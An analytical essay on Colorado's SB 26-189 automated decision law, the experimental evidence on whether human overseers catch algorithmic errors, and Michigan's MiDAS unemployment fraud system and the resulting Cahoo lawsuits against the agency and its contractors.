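SB 26-189 covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses in a decision about an individual. The law applies if the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services and benefits. The definition does not require the technology to learn or infer, so it could cover a fixed formula that the EU AI Act would probably leave out. The law does exclude calculators, databases and simple spreadsheets.

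The developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used in training, so far as it knows them
- the tool's known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

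The developer must also tell deployers about material updates and keep records for three years. But it has no duty to design the tool so that a person can oversee it, which is the core of what the EU law requires of developers. The software company in the hypothetical benefits case could keep selling a screen with a bare score and two buttons, as long as it documented the score's limitations.

The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. On request, it must also name the tool, its developer and the sources of the personal data, so a person who suspects that the tool was at fault can at least find out which company made it. Deployers must also keep their records for three years,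 whereas the EU Act's minimum for logs is six months.

### Human review comes after the decision, and on request

Under the EU Act, someone must oversee a high-risk system while it operates. Colorado instead gives a person who receives an adverse decision the right to request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output".

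That would help the cleaner with the duplicated wage, if the law covered her agency. A reviewer who compared her payslips with the database would probably find the error, and she would also have a right to correct the data. But the standard applies only to reviews that people request, so she would have to ask for one, and the caseworker's several hundred approvals a day would not in themselves break the law.

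The deployer's duty to provide the review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the attorney general's department adopted on 19 November 2026, a company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and whether qualified reviewers are available. The October draft, summarised in Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), was more detailed. It presumed that review was reasonable when a decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter, and gave the deployer 45 days to complete it, which is a long time for someone already behind on the rent.

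A deployer can avoid all these duties if it shows that the tool did not materially influence the decision. Under the adopted rules, a tool can materially influence a decision even if a person makes the final choice. *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who reads an AI ranking and mostly interviews the people at the top. The October draft presumed influence when the decision-maker saw an individual score and the decision matched it. A deployer could rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that its staff independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Deployers therefore have some reason to ensure that staff exercise real judgement, but also a strong reason to claim that they did even if they did not.

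Business groups and consumer advocates disagreed about this presumption at a public hearing on 26 October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers wanted the test to depend on whether the person actually relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department should narrow the presumption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest group, took the other side with two allies. Their *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) welcomed the department's decision to write rules, and in October EPIC and its allies urged the department to strengthen them.

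### How the law divides fault

Section 6-1-1707 is the part of SB 26-189 that deals with compensation. It applies to lawsuits alleging unlawful discrimination under state law, where a covered tool materially influenced the decision. It probably doesn't cover the cleaner's case, because a duplicated wage is an error, not discrimination. She would have to rely entirely on other law.

Suppose instead that a Denver property manager rejects a woman's rental application because a tenant-screening tool gave her a low score, and a court finds that the tool systematically marked down people of her national origin. Section 6-1-1707 has four main effects in that lawsuit.

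The court must allocate fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. For example, the developer might have trained the tool on skewed files, and the property manager who deployed it might have ignored a year of complaints.

The developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough to meet this condition. Suppose the developer's manual tells staff to open the applicant's file before acting on a low score, and the manager's staff never do. The developer will argue that it never documented such a use, so its instructions for human review also serve as a defence. That argument is much weaker if its advertisements promised that staff could stop opening files.

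**No new joint liability.** The section does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law".

**Limits on indemnity.** A contract term is void if it makes one party cover damages that the other owes under this section for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Without this ban, a large software company that was 70% at fault could use its standard terms to pass the whole cost to a small customer. An indemnity in the developer's favour can stand, however, if the customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Either party can still buy insurance.

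The ban covers only discrimination, so an agency and its software supplier could still agree that one of them will bear the whole cost of wrongly stopped benefits.

### What the victim collects

If the rejected tenant's loss is $100,000 and the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the property manager 30%, the amount she collects depends on who can pay and which form of liability applies.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
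|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer is insolvent | $30,000 | $100,000, all from the property manager |
| Property manager is insolvent or immune | $70,000 | $100,000, all from the developer |

If the developer goes bankrupt, the form of liability determines whether the tenant or the property manager loses $70,000. Price and Beck's objection to making a company in the manager's position pay is fair, because the manager would pay more than three times its share. But the tenant had no say in which software the manager bought.

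The victim in the bottom row might still receive only $70,000, because some legal systems don't let a victim collect an immune party's share from the other defendant, even where joint and several liability applies.

Under SB 26-189, existing law determines which of the two columns applies. Colorado's general rule for injury claims limits each defendant's liability to its own percentage of fault, so the left-hand column is more likely to apply, but the new law does not settle whether that rule governs discrimination claims. Under Rodriguez's 2025 amendment, the right-hand column would have applied whenever the manager had used the tool for its advertised purpose.

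Courts must also look to existing law to decide whether they can assign part of the fault to the victim, whether a public body is immune, and how the victim proves discrimination. Under the section, a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination suit, but the Act creates no new right to sue, so it is unclear how far the section extends liability to developers. Business groups argued in 2025 that software companies do not make the hiring decisions that discrimination law regulates, and developers will probably repeat that argument in court.

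Several liability also makes it risky to sue only one party. If the tenant sued the property manager alone, the manager could argue that the developer was mostly at fault, and the tenant might recover only $30,000. She would do better to sue both, and the Act preserves the ordinary court rules that let her do so.

### Enforcement without private lawsuits

If a deployer never sends the required notice, or refuses a review without good reason, the person affected cannot sue over that breach. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, and the Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. People keep their existing rights to sue, and a company cannot use compliance with the Act as a defense.

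If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he must issue a notice and give the company 60 days to do so before taking action. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. A deployer might cure a violation by starting to offer reviews, which would not necessarily help people it had already turned away. Crenshaw wants the rules to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" refer to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. The requirement to offer a cure expires in January 2030.

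The Act also exempts some sectors from most of its duties, including insurers that already comply with a separate Colorado statute and most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law. The health-care exemption does not extend to section 6-1-1707, so a hospital could still be liable for its share of fault in a discrimination case.

### Fraud tools and public agencies

A further limit affects public benefits. The Act's definition of a consequential decision leaves out activities that involve fraud-prevention technology, such as identity checks, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". It is unclear whether "required" limits the whole list or only the last item. On a broad reading, a tool that scores benefit claims for fraud is exempt even if its scores stop people's payments. A claimant could reply that ending a benefit is an eligibility decision,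 which the Act expressly covers, whatever the agency calls the tool. This dispute would arise over a system like Michigan's, which automatically accused unemployment claimants of fraud.

The second limit, which may matter more, is that the Act may not cover public agencies. It defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered tool. Mondaq reports that the attorney general's department said in a cover letter on 6 October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. The letter does not bind a court, and the Act's list of covered decisions includes essential government services and public benefits. If the department is right, it is not obvious whose benefit decisions the Act was meant to cover. Perhaps it covers private contractors that decide claims on an agency's behalf. Under the October draft,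 however, the organisation that makes the decision remains the deployer even if a third party runs the tool. When an agency makes its own decisions with a contractor's software, there could therefore be no deployer under the Act.

If the agency is not a deployer, the developer's duties would also be weaker. The software company has to give its documentation to "each deployer", so it could argue that it owes the agency no instructions for human review. In a discrimination suit, it could also argue that section 6-1-1707 makes a developer liable only when "a deployer" used its tool as intended. A claimant might still be able to sue the company under other law. Colorado might therefore impose oversight duties on neither organisation in the invented case.

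### Rules adopted, enforcement on hold

The rules were not final when the department adopted them. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (Moore & Van Allen, 2026) explains that the attorney general must issue a formal opinion, the department must file the rules with the Secretary of State, and they become final 20 days after publication. The department had refused to delay the start date but promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations taking effect.

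Companies may get a delay anyway because of the xAI lawsuit. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which also covers the replacement law, xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. If that period began on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. The attorney general can never investigate or pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order sets no end date for this restriction if xAI doesn't file. But it binds only the attorney general, so a tenant whom a property manager rejects in January 2027 could still bring a discrimination suit and ask the court to divide the fault under section 6-1-1707.

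From January 2028 the attorney general must report to legislators every year on enforcement. The report must count actions against developers and deployers separately, along with the cure periods offered to each group and the failures to cure. These figures would show whether enforcement reaches the companies that build the tools or mostly the companies that use them. They will not include private discrimination suits or what victims recovered. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day cure, which expires on 1 January 2030, so there will be only two reports unless legislators extend it.

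## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

The EU AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 both rely on a person at the deployer to catch errors the developer missed. Neither law specifies how many errors that person has to catch.

Psychologists and economists have tested how well human overseers catch errors. Most of their experiments involve one reviewer and one source of advice. Only a few involve a reviewer who knows that another checker has already reviewed the work, although a caseworker using an AI tool is in that position whenever its developer tested it before selling it.

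### A wrong mark with the answer beside it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was always three points off. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered a new mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

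When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought an AI had given it. The raw difference is about 14%, and the reported 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the original mark was too generous, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI made no measurable difference.

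The teachers only had to count correct answers, yet they left much of the error uncorrected even when it was attributed to a colleague. Attributing it to an AI made them somewhat worse at correcting it, to the pupil's disadvantage. Wrongly stopping a benefit likewise harms the person being assessed. But this was a survey with one exercise per teacher and no real pupil, and teachers may take more care over their own classes.

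Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they rated the AI as more capable and, to a lesser extent, more responsible. In the researchers' analysis, these two perceptions account for over half of the effect. But the teachers rated the AI after entering their marks, so some may have rated it highly to justify leaving its mark alone.

### A warning about discrimination

In a larger test, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals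 earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias. In the Commission's own summary, EU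 Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The result supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt that a warning on a login screen would meet the EU Act's requirements. However, most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI completely, which gave them a reason to ignore the warning. The experiment therefore tested whether people resist a tool they know to be discriminatory when resisting costs them money, not whether they notice a hidden fault. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

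### Overseers also reject good advice

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Radiologists seem to have the same problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

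People may also accept advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments on public-sector decisions in which participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. The experimenters found no sign of automation bias, as participants treated an algorithm's prediction much like a human expert's. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A benefits caseworker could dismiss what seems a reasonable share of flags overall and still approve almost every flag on one group of claimants.

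Some real overseers do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child welfare staff overrode many of the wrong scores their software showed them.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot perform the checks these policies demand, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a controversial algorithm on the promise that a human will check it. When the algorithm injures someone, the agency and its vendor can shift the blame to that human, who becomes a "moral crumple zone".

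The experiments support a weaker version of the first claim. Overseers seem to catch some errors and miss many. The Greek teachers closed roughly half of a three-point gap, and Green himself cites the child welfare staff who overrode many errors. The errors that overseers miss are still a serious problem for a law that treats the overseer as the main protection against a bad tool.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to judge because none of these experiments tested whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms. Evidence for it has to come from real government programmes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says human review is still the default answer in American proposals on government AI, and warns that it may not preserve accountability.

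Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. In the invented benefits case, the agency would have to show, before using the fraud tool, that a caseworker with several hundred flags a day could spot a duplicated wage. The rule would shift the burden from the caseworker to the agency. It would affect the software company less, mainly through lost sales.

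### Time, training, authority and accountability

The usual reply to Green is that overseers fail because their employers give them an impossible job. Green partly agrees, and told the *Financial Times* that overseers handle many cases on tight schedules (reproduced in Ford School, 2025). If better conditions would fix the problem, the right response is to enforce rules like the EU Act's requirement that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. The evidence is much stronger for some improvements than for others.

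*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, warns that overloaded reviewers drift into "ceremonial sign-off", although it notes that most independent evaluations took place in simulated conditions. More time per flag would probably help the caseworker, but the Greek teachers left errors in place even on a task that should take seconds.

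**Training.** *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets changed their answers less often after receiving advice. The researchers suggest that training may be the reason, but they did not test this, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Changing answers less often also does not necessarily mean catching more errors. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with explanation and several rounds of practice.

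The teachers and the recruiters could freely override the advice, so permission to override does not guarantee that people will use it well. But it is surely necessary, since a caseworker needs the power to change a decision in order to correct it.

*Computer Says No* (2021) summarises work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias.

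Personal accountability is also the remedy that conflicts most with Green's worry. A caseworker who must answer for each approval may read the file more carefully, but she also becomes the obvious person to blame. One way around this is to give overseers direct contact with the people their decisions affect. *Computer Says No* suggests this might encourage them to examine the machine's suggestions more thoroughly. A caseworker who had to telephone the cleaner before stopping her payments would probably have learned about the duplicated wage within a few minutes, without being threatened with discipline.

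Developers and deployers both have reason to want overseers tested, and The Parliament Magazine piece calls for the AI Act to make such tests compulsory. An agency could run a less expensive test than the experiments Laux and Ruschemeier considered by inserting a few files with known errors into each caseworker's queue and counting how many she catches. The result would be useful evidence if the agency and its supplier later blamed each other.

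### When someone else has already checked

A tired reviewer might miss errors under any legal arrangement, but splitting oversight might also lead each party to take less care because it expects the other to catch what it misses. This would be an example of social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone.

Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people catch a robot's errors by having 42 students search blurred images of circuit boards for defects. Each student used a mouse to move a small window that brought one area at a time into focus. There were 320 images in four equal blocks, with 24 defects in each block. One group of 22 worked alone. The other 20 were told that a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red, and they had to double-check its work. The robot did not actually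 inspect the boards. Its marks were perfect for the first three blocks, but it missed five defects in the last.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students who followed the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered almost the same share of each board, spent about the same time on it, and reported high effort and a sense of responsibility. The researchers think that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, time stamps would not expose this kind of failure, though they might expose a caseworker who approves flags in three seconds.

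A second check still helped. The table shows estimates, based on the researchers' figures, of how many of the 96 defects would be missed under each arrangement, assuming nobody removes the robot's correct marks.

| Who checks the boards | Defects that escape, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | about 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a person who relies on it | 1.7 |
| The robot, then a person as attentive as one working alone | 0.8 |

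Adding the person cut the number of defects the robot missed by about two thirds, but more than twice as many still escaped as would have with a fully attentive person. A developer who assumed an attentive overseer when calculating a tool's safety would overestimate it.

The experiment is small, and its main result is not very secure. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the same test statistic gives about 0.07 on a two-sided test, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The result could also have a cause other than loafing. The students with the robot had gone through 240 images without an unmarked defect to find, and people may be worse at spotting things they have stopped expecting. For a benefits agency the distinction may not matter, because a tool that is usually right gives staff reason both to loaf and to stop expecting errors.

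In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, described by Cymek and colleagues, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people working alone. This is a reason for caution about the EU Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. The rule is likely to work better if the second person cannot see the first one's answer. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found no difference in performance between participants who filled gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot, although participants tended to report the least effort with the robot.

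*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that online fact-checkers put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, even though they gave AI predictions too little weight overall.

All of this evidence concerns the person who checks second, so it is of very little use for understanding two parties who each rely on the other. The robot could not respond to a student's later check by inspecting less carefully, but a software company can test its tool less because the manual requires human review. The participants were also individuals, mostly working for an hour or two, whereas a developer and a deployer are organisations with budgets, contracts and lawyers. These differences might make the problem worse, since both organisations save money by relying on each other, or better, since a contract can require each to prove what it checked. *Beyond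 accuracy* (2026) recommends that providers and public bodies record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Such records should reduce loafing, which is strongest when nobody can identify individual contributions, but the paper did not test how well reviewers perform.

None of these experiments directly tested whether dividing oversight makes both parties careless. That idea is inferred from people who checked less carefully when they checked second. A direct test would need one team to decide how thoroughly to test a tool before handing it over, and another to decide how many people should review its output. Each team would pay for its own precautions, and the experimenters could vary whether each owed the whole loss from a missed error or only its own share.

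## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: an agency, two contractors and ten years of lawsuits

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse people of benefit fraud, fine them and seize their tax refunds and wages. Unlike in the experiments above, there was often no person between the system's output and the final decision.

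The agency set the rules. FAST Enterprises, a software company, built the system, MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency and managed the project. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules, and did not use machine learning. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The EU AI Act would probably not cover MiDAS, and Colorado's new law might exempt it as fraud prevention.

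### Two questions and eight answers

An investigation began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their recorded wages. The wage records covered three months at a time, so MiDAS divided the total by 13 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every week. The judges in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeal ruling in the same lawsuit, call this "income spreading". The dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and then earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would assume that she earned $100 in each week of January and wrongly treat her benefits as improper.

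MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire that did not use the word "fraud". The first question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and answering "No" made no difference. The second asked "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" and offered eight answers.

| Response to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else reported for me, or someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
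| Not yet paid when reporting, reported net pay, did not understand how to report, or thought the employer had reported | Overpayment by mistake, to be repaid |
| "Other" | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

If a victim of identity theft truthfully answered that someone else had filed the claim, MiDAS would find the victim guilty of fraud. Fraud differs from error only in intent, and Lawson noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine intent.

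According to the dissent, the US Labor Department found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from people who had not replied. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so it contacted many people who had long since stopped claiming, at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer used. Most had ten days to answer. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up.

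After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent three separate letters, two of them with the same title. They demanded repayment, a penalty of up to four times the benefits, and interest of 1% a month. By the dissenting judge's figures, $400 in benefits could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. Claimants had 30 days to appeal and could call a help line, but state auditors found that the agency had left over 90% of calls to it unanswered. If a claimant did not appeal, MiDAS took their tax refunds and, if those were not enough, their wages.

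Agency staff took part in some cases and could make the fraud finding themselves, but they had to use the same logic trees, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud whoever handled the file. The caseworker in the invented case, by contrast, could dismiss a flag. The records also made it hard to tell whether a person had been involved at all. In one claimant's file, several steps were marked "batch", the label for an automatic change, and took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings.

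### Patti Jo Cahoo and the other claimants

Patti Jo Cahoo drew unemployment benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer told the agency that she had quit. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and sent her a generic email telling her to check it. Because she did not reply, the agency, using MiDAS, found a year later that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

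She discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop the bankruptcy from cancelling the debt, and about a month later it reversed the fraud finding. It did so because the state had settled another lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review its automatic findings. That settlement covered only the agency's future conduct and paid no damages, so in March 2017 Cahoo and others sued for the harm already done.

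Cahoo was partly to blame. She had chosen electronic notices and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, and somebody had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. But if she had opened the questionnaire, she would have learned only that someone had raised "a question of eligibility" about benefits she no longer received.

The other claimants' cases show different faults:

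- Khadija Cole's file recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, which looks like income spreading. The agency charged her more than $24,000.
- Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address in December 2014. It never sent the questionnaire again, and she learned of the finding when it took her tax refund.
- Kristen Mendyk lost $5,983.71 in refunds and wages while the agency's letters to her came back undelivered. She admitted reporting her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake.

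Cole and Mendyk had also signed agreements with the agency in 2017 admitting fraud. Lawson ruled that those admissions could reduce their damages but did not defeat their claim that the process was unfair. He dismissed the fifth claimant, Hyon Pak, because Pak had received and answered the older, clearer questionnaires and because staff had handled his case.

### How many people MiDAS wrongly accused

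The most widely repeated figure is that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong. It comes from a review of 22,427 automatic findings, which court documents attribute to Michigan's auditor general, and implies about 20,900 false accusations in that group. But Lawson recorded in March 2021, in a second ruling titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, that the claimants' lawyers had conceded that the state never produced the audit report they cited. The lawyers had taken the figure from news articles.

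The totals differ because one counts fraud findings and the other counts people. The state gave evidence that MiDAS had been involved in 67,740 findings, including some in which staff did part of the work. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that the claimants were among as many as 40,000 people. One person could receive several findings (Mendyk had three and Pak had four), so more than 60,000 findings is compatible with around 40,000 people.

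The claimants' lawyers argued that at least half of the 67,740 findings were wrong, or about 34,000. A 93% error rate across all of them would mean about 63,000 wrong findings, but that rate came from fully automatic cases and may not hold for the rest. The safest estimate is that MiDAS produced tens of thousands of false fraud findings.

### Who designed it and who approved it

The state hired CSG, the first of the two contractors, in 2010 to help write the request for bids and then to run the project office. CSG recommended income spreading for cases in which the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible wage records. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. The request for bids, which relied on CSG's expertise, required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types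 without staff intervention".

But CSG also recommended safeguards that the agency did not adopt. It wanted the questionnaire to make clear that it concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. It also suggested that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. This oversight would have been fairly weak, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, which would have given overworked examiners a good reason to agree.

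FAST signed a contract in August 2011 to configure "almost all aspects of" MiDAS, train the agency's staff and develop templates for the letters and questionnaires. It promised that the system would comply with state and federal law. The agency supplied the logic trees. The agency's project leader, Clayton Tierney, testified that FAST's employees also helped write the wording of the forms, but two other agency officials testified that no contractor had.

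A team under Susan Easton at the agency drafted the forms, which went to the legal department, then to Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policies and procedures group, and finally to the agency's director. Easton could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave claimants due process. Geskey said he had not personally reviewed whether certain forms were legally sufficient. Any of these offices might therefore have assumed that another had checked a form.

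Sharon Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, six months after MiDAS started. She had final authority over forms and changes to the system, and both the questionnaire and the fraud notice carried her name under the words "authorized by". Geskey testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees for fraud, because a finding should rest on real evidence, and that his advice "went unheeded". The record doesn't show whether he gave that advice to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor Steve Arwood, or both.

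In August 2015 Moffett-Massey switched off automatic fraud adjudication after staff reported that MiDAS was attaching fraud findings to matters such as late filing. On 4 September a US Labor Department official emailed her that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make such findings. A week later she defended the discontinued practice in a reply drafted by Geskey, a lawyer who had objected to the rules behind it. She wrote that agency staff had spent "countless hours" on the federal rules and found no such limit. In November the department reported that the agency's practices had broken federal law in six ways.

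The Labor Department helped fund the agency's work and had real power over it, but did not object until almost two years after MiDAS began. Some administrative judges who heard claimants' appeals had also raised concerns about how the agency handled them. According to the 2023 dissent, the agency removed those judges from fraud cases.

### Suing the contractors instead of the state

Sovereign immunity prevented Cahoo and her co-claimants from obtaining damages from Michigan in federal court. They sued agency officials personally, along with FAST, CSG and a third contractor, SAS Institute, which had supplied fraud-detection software and was out of the case by late 2020. The contractors argued that the lawsuit could not go ahead without the state. Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), because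 a person harmed by several wrongdoers can sue one without the others.

In the same ruling, Lawson dismissed the claims against Tierney and the contractors' employees because the plaintiffs had not explained in the complaint what each of them had done. He later wrote, however, that Tierney appeared to have had more responsibility for the project than anyone else at the agency.

The negligence and defective design claims also ended at this stage, leaving only constitutional claims against the contractors. Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue over constitutional violations only if the defendant was exercising state power. A private company that exercises state power is called a "state actor".

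Over the next four years FAST and CSG offered four main defences.

The companies argued that the claimants had suffered no injury because agency staff had decided most of the cases, automatic adjudication was a "myth" and the software used no artificial intelligence. Lawson replied that this was irrelevant because the claimants complained of losing property without fair notice, which could happen even if a person had applied the logic trees.

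Both companies argued that they had not caused the harm and blamed the agency, which had final authority over MiDAS. In December 2020 Lawson had to decide only whether the harm was "fairly traceable" to them. He found CSG's case harder to decide, because giving advice alone might not have been enough, but CSG had also managed the project. In March 2021 he applied a stricter test, based on whether the harm would have happened without the company's conduct and whether it was foreseeable.

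CSG met the first part because the state could not have developed MiDAS without it. CSG met the second because an agency would foreseeably follow the recommendations of the expert it had hired, including income spreading and more frequent fraud findings. Lawson thought FAST had a better argument, since it may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had built a system that gave people almost no chance to respond, and it had promised that the system would be lawful.

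FAST argued that it had acted in good faith because it had followed the agency's instructions and no law at the time prohibited automatic adjudication. Lawson answered that Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. He also compared FAST's argument to the discredited defence of "just following orders".

A company does not become a state actor just by working under a government contract. In January 2022, in a further *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* ruling, Lawson found that these two companies had done much more than that. Their employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to Tierney.

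These defences were difficult to combine. The more FAST insisted that it had only followed the state's instructions, the harder it was to argue that it was not a state actor.

Lawson decided only that a jury could find against the companies, and FAST still had good arguments to make at trial. The agency had adopted its policy of treating silence as fraud before it began working with FAST. The claimants also said that they had never read the forms, which made it hard to show that bad wording had harmed them. Lawson inferred from their online account logs that they might have read the forms. That inference helped the claimants on causation but made it harder for them to argue that the notices had never reached them.

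### Immunity for the two remaining officials

Qualified immunity protects government officials from damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. Lawson denied CSG this immunity in 2018. A private company that competes for contracts can negotiate who bears liability, ask for an indemnity and buy insurance, so it does not need the same protection as an official.

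The officials eventually had more success, but in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019, summarised by Justia) the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the due process claim against them go ahead. The claimants alleged that the state had ended benefits and seized refunds without meaningful process beforehand, and the court found that the right to a prior hearing was clearly established. It rejected the officials' argument that new technology made the law unclear, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself".

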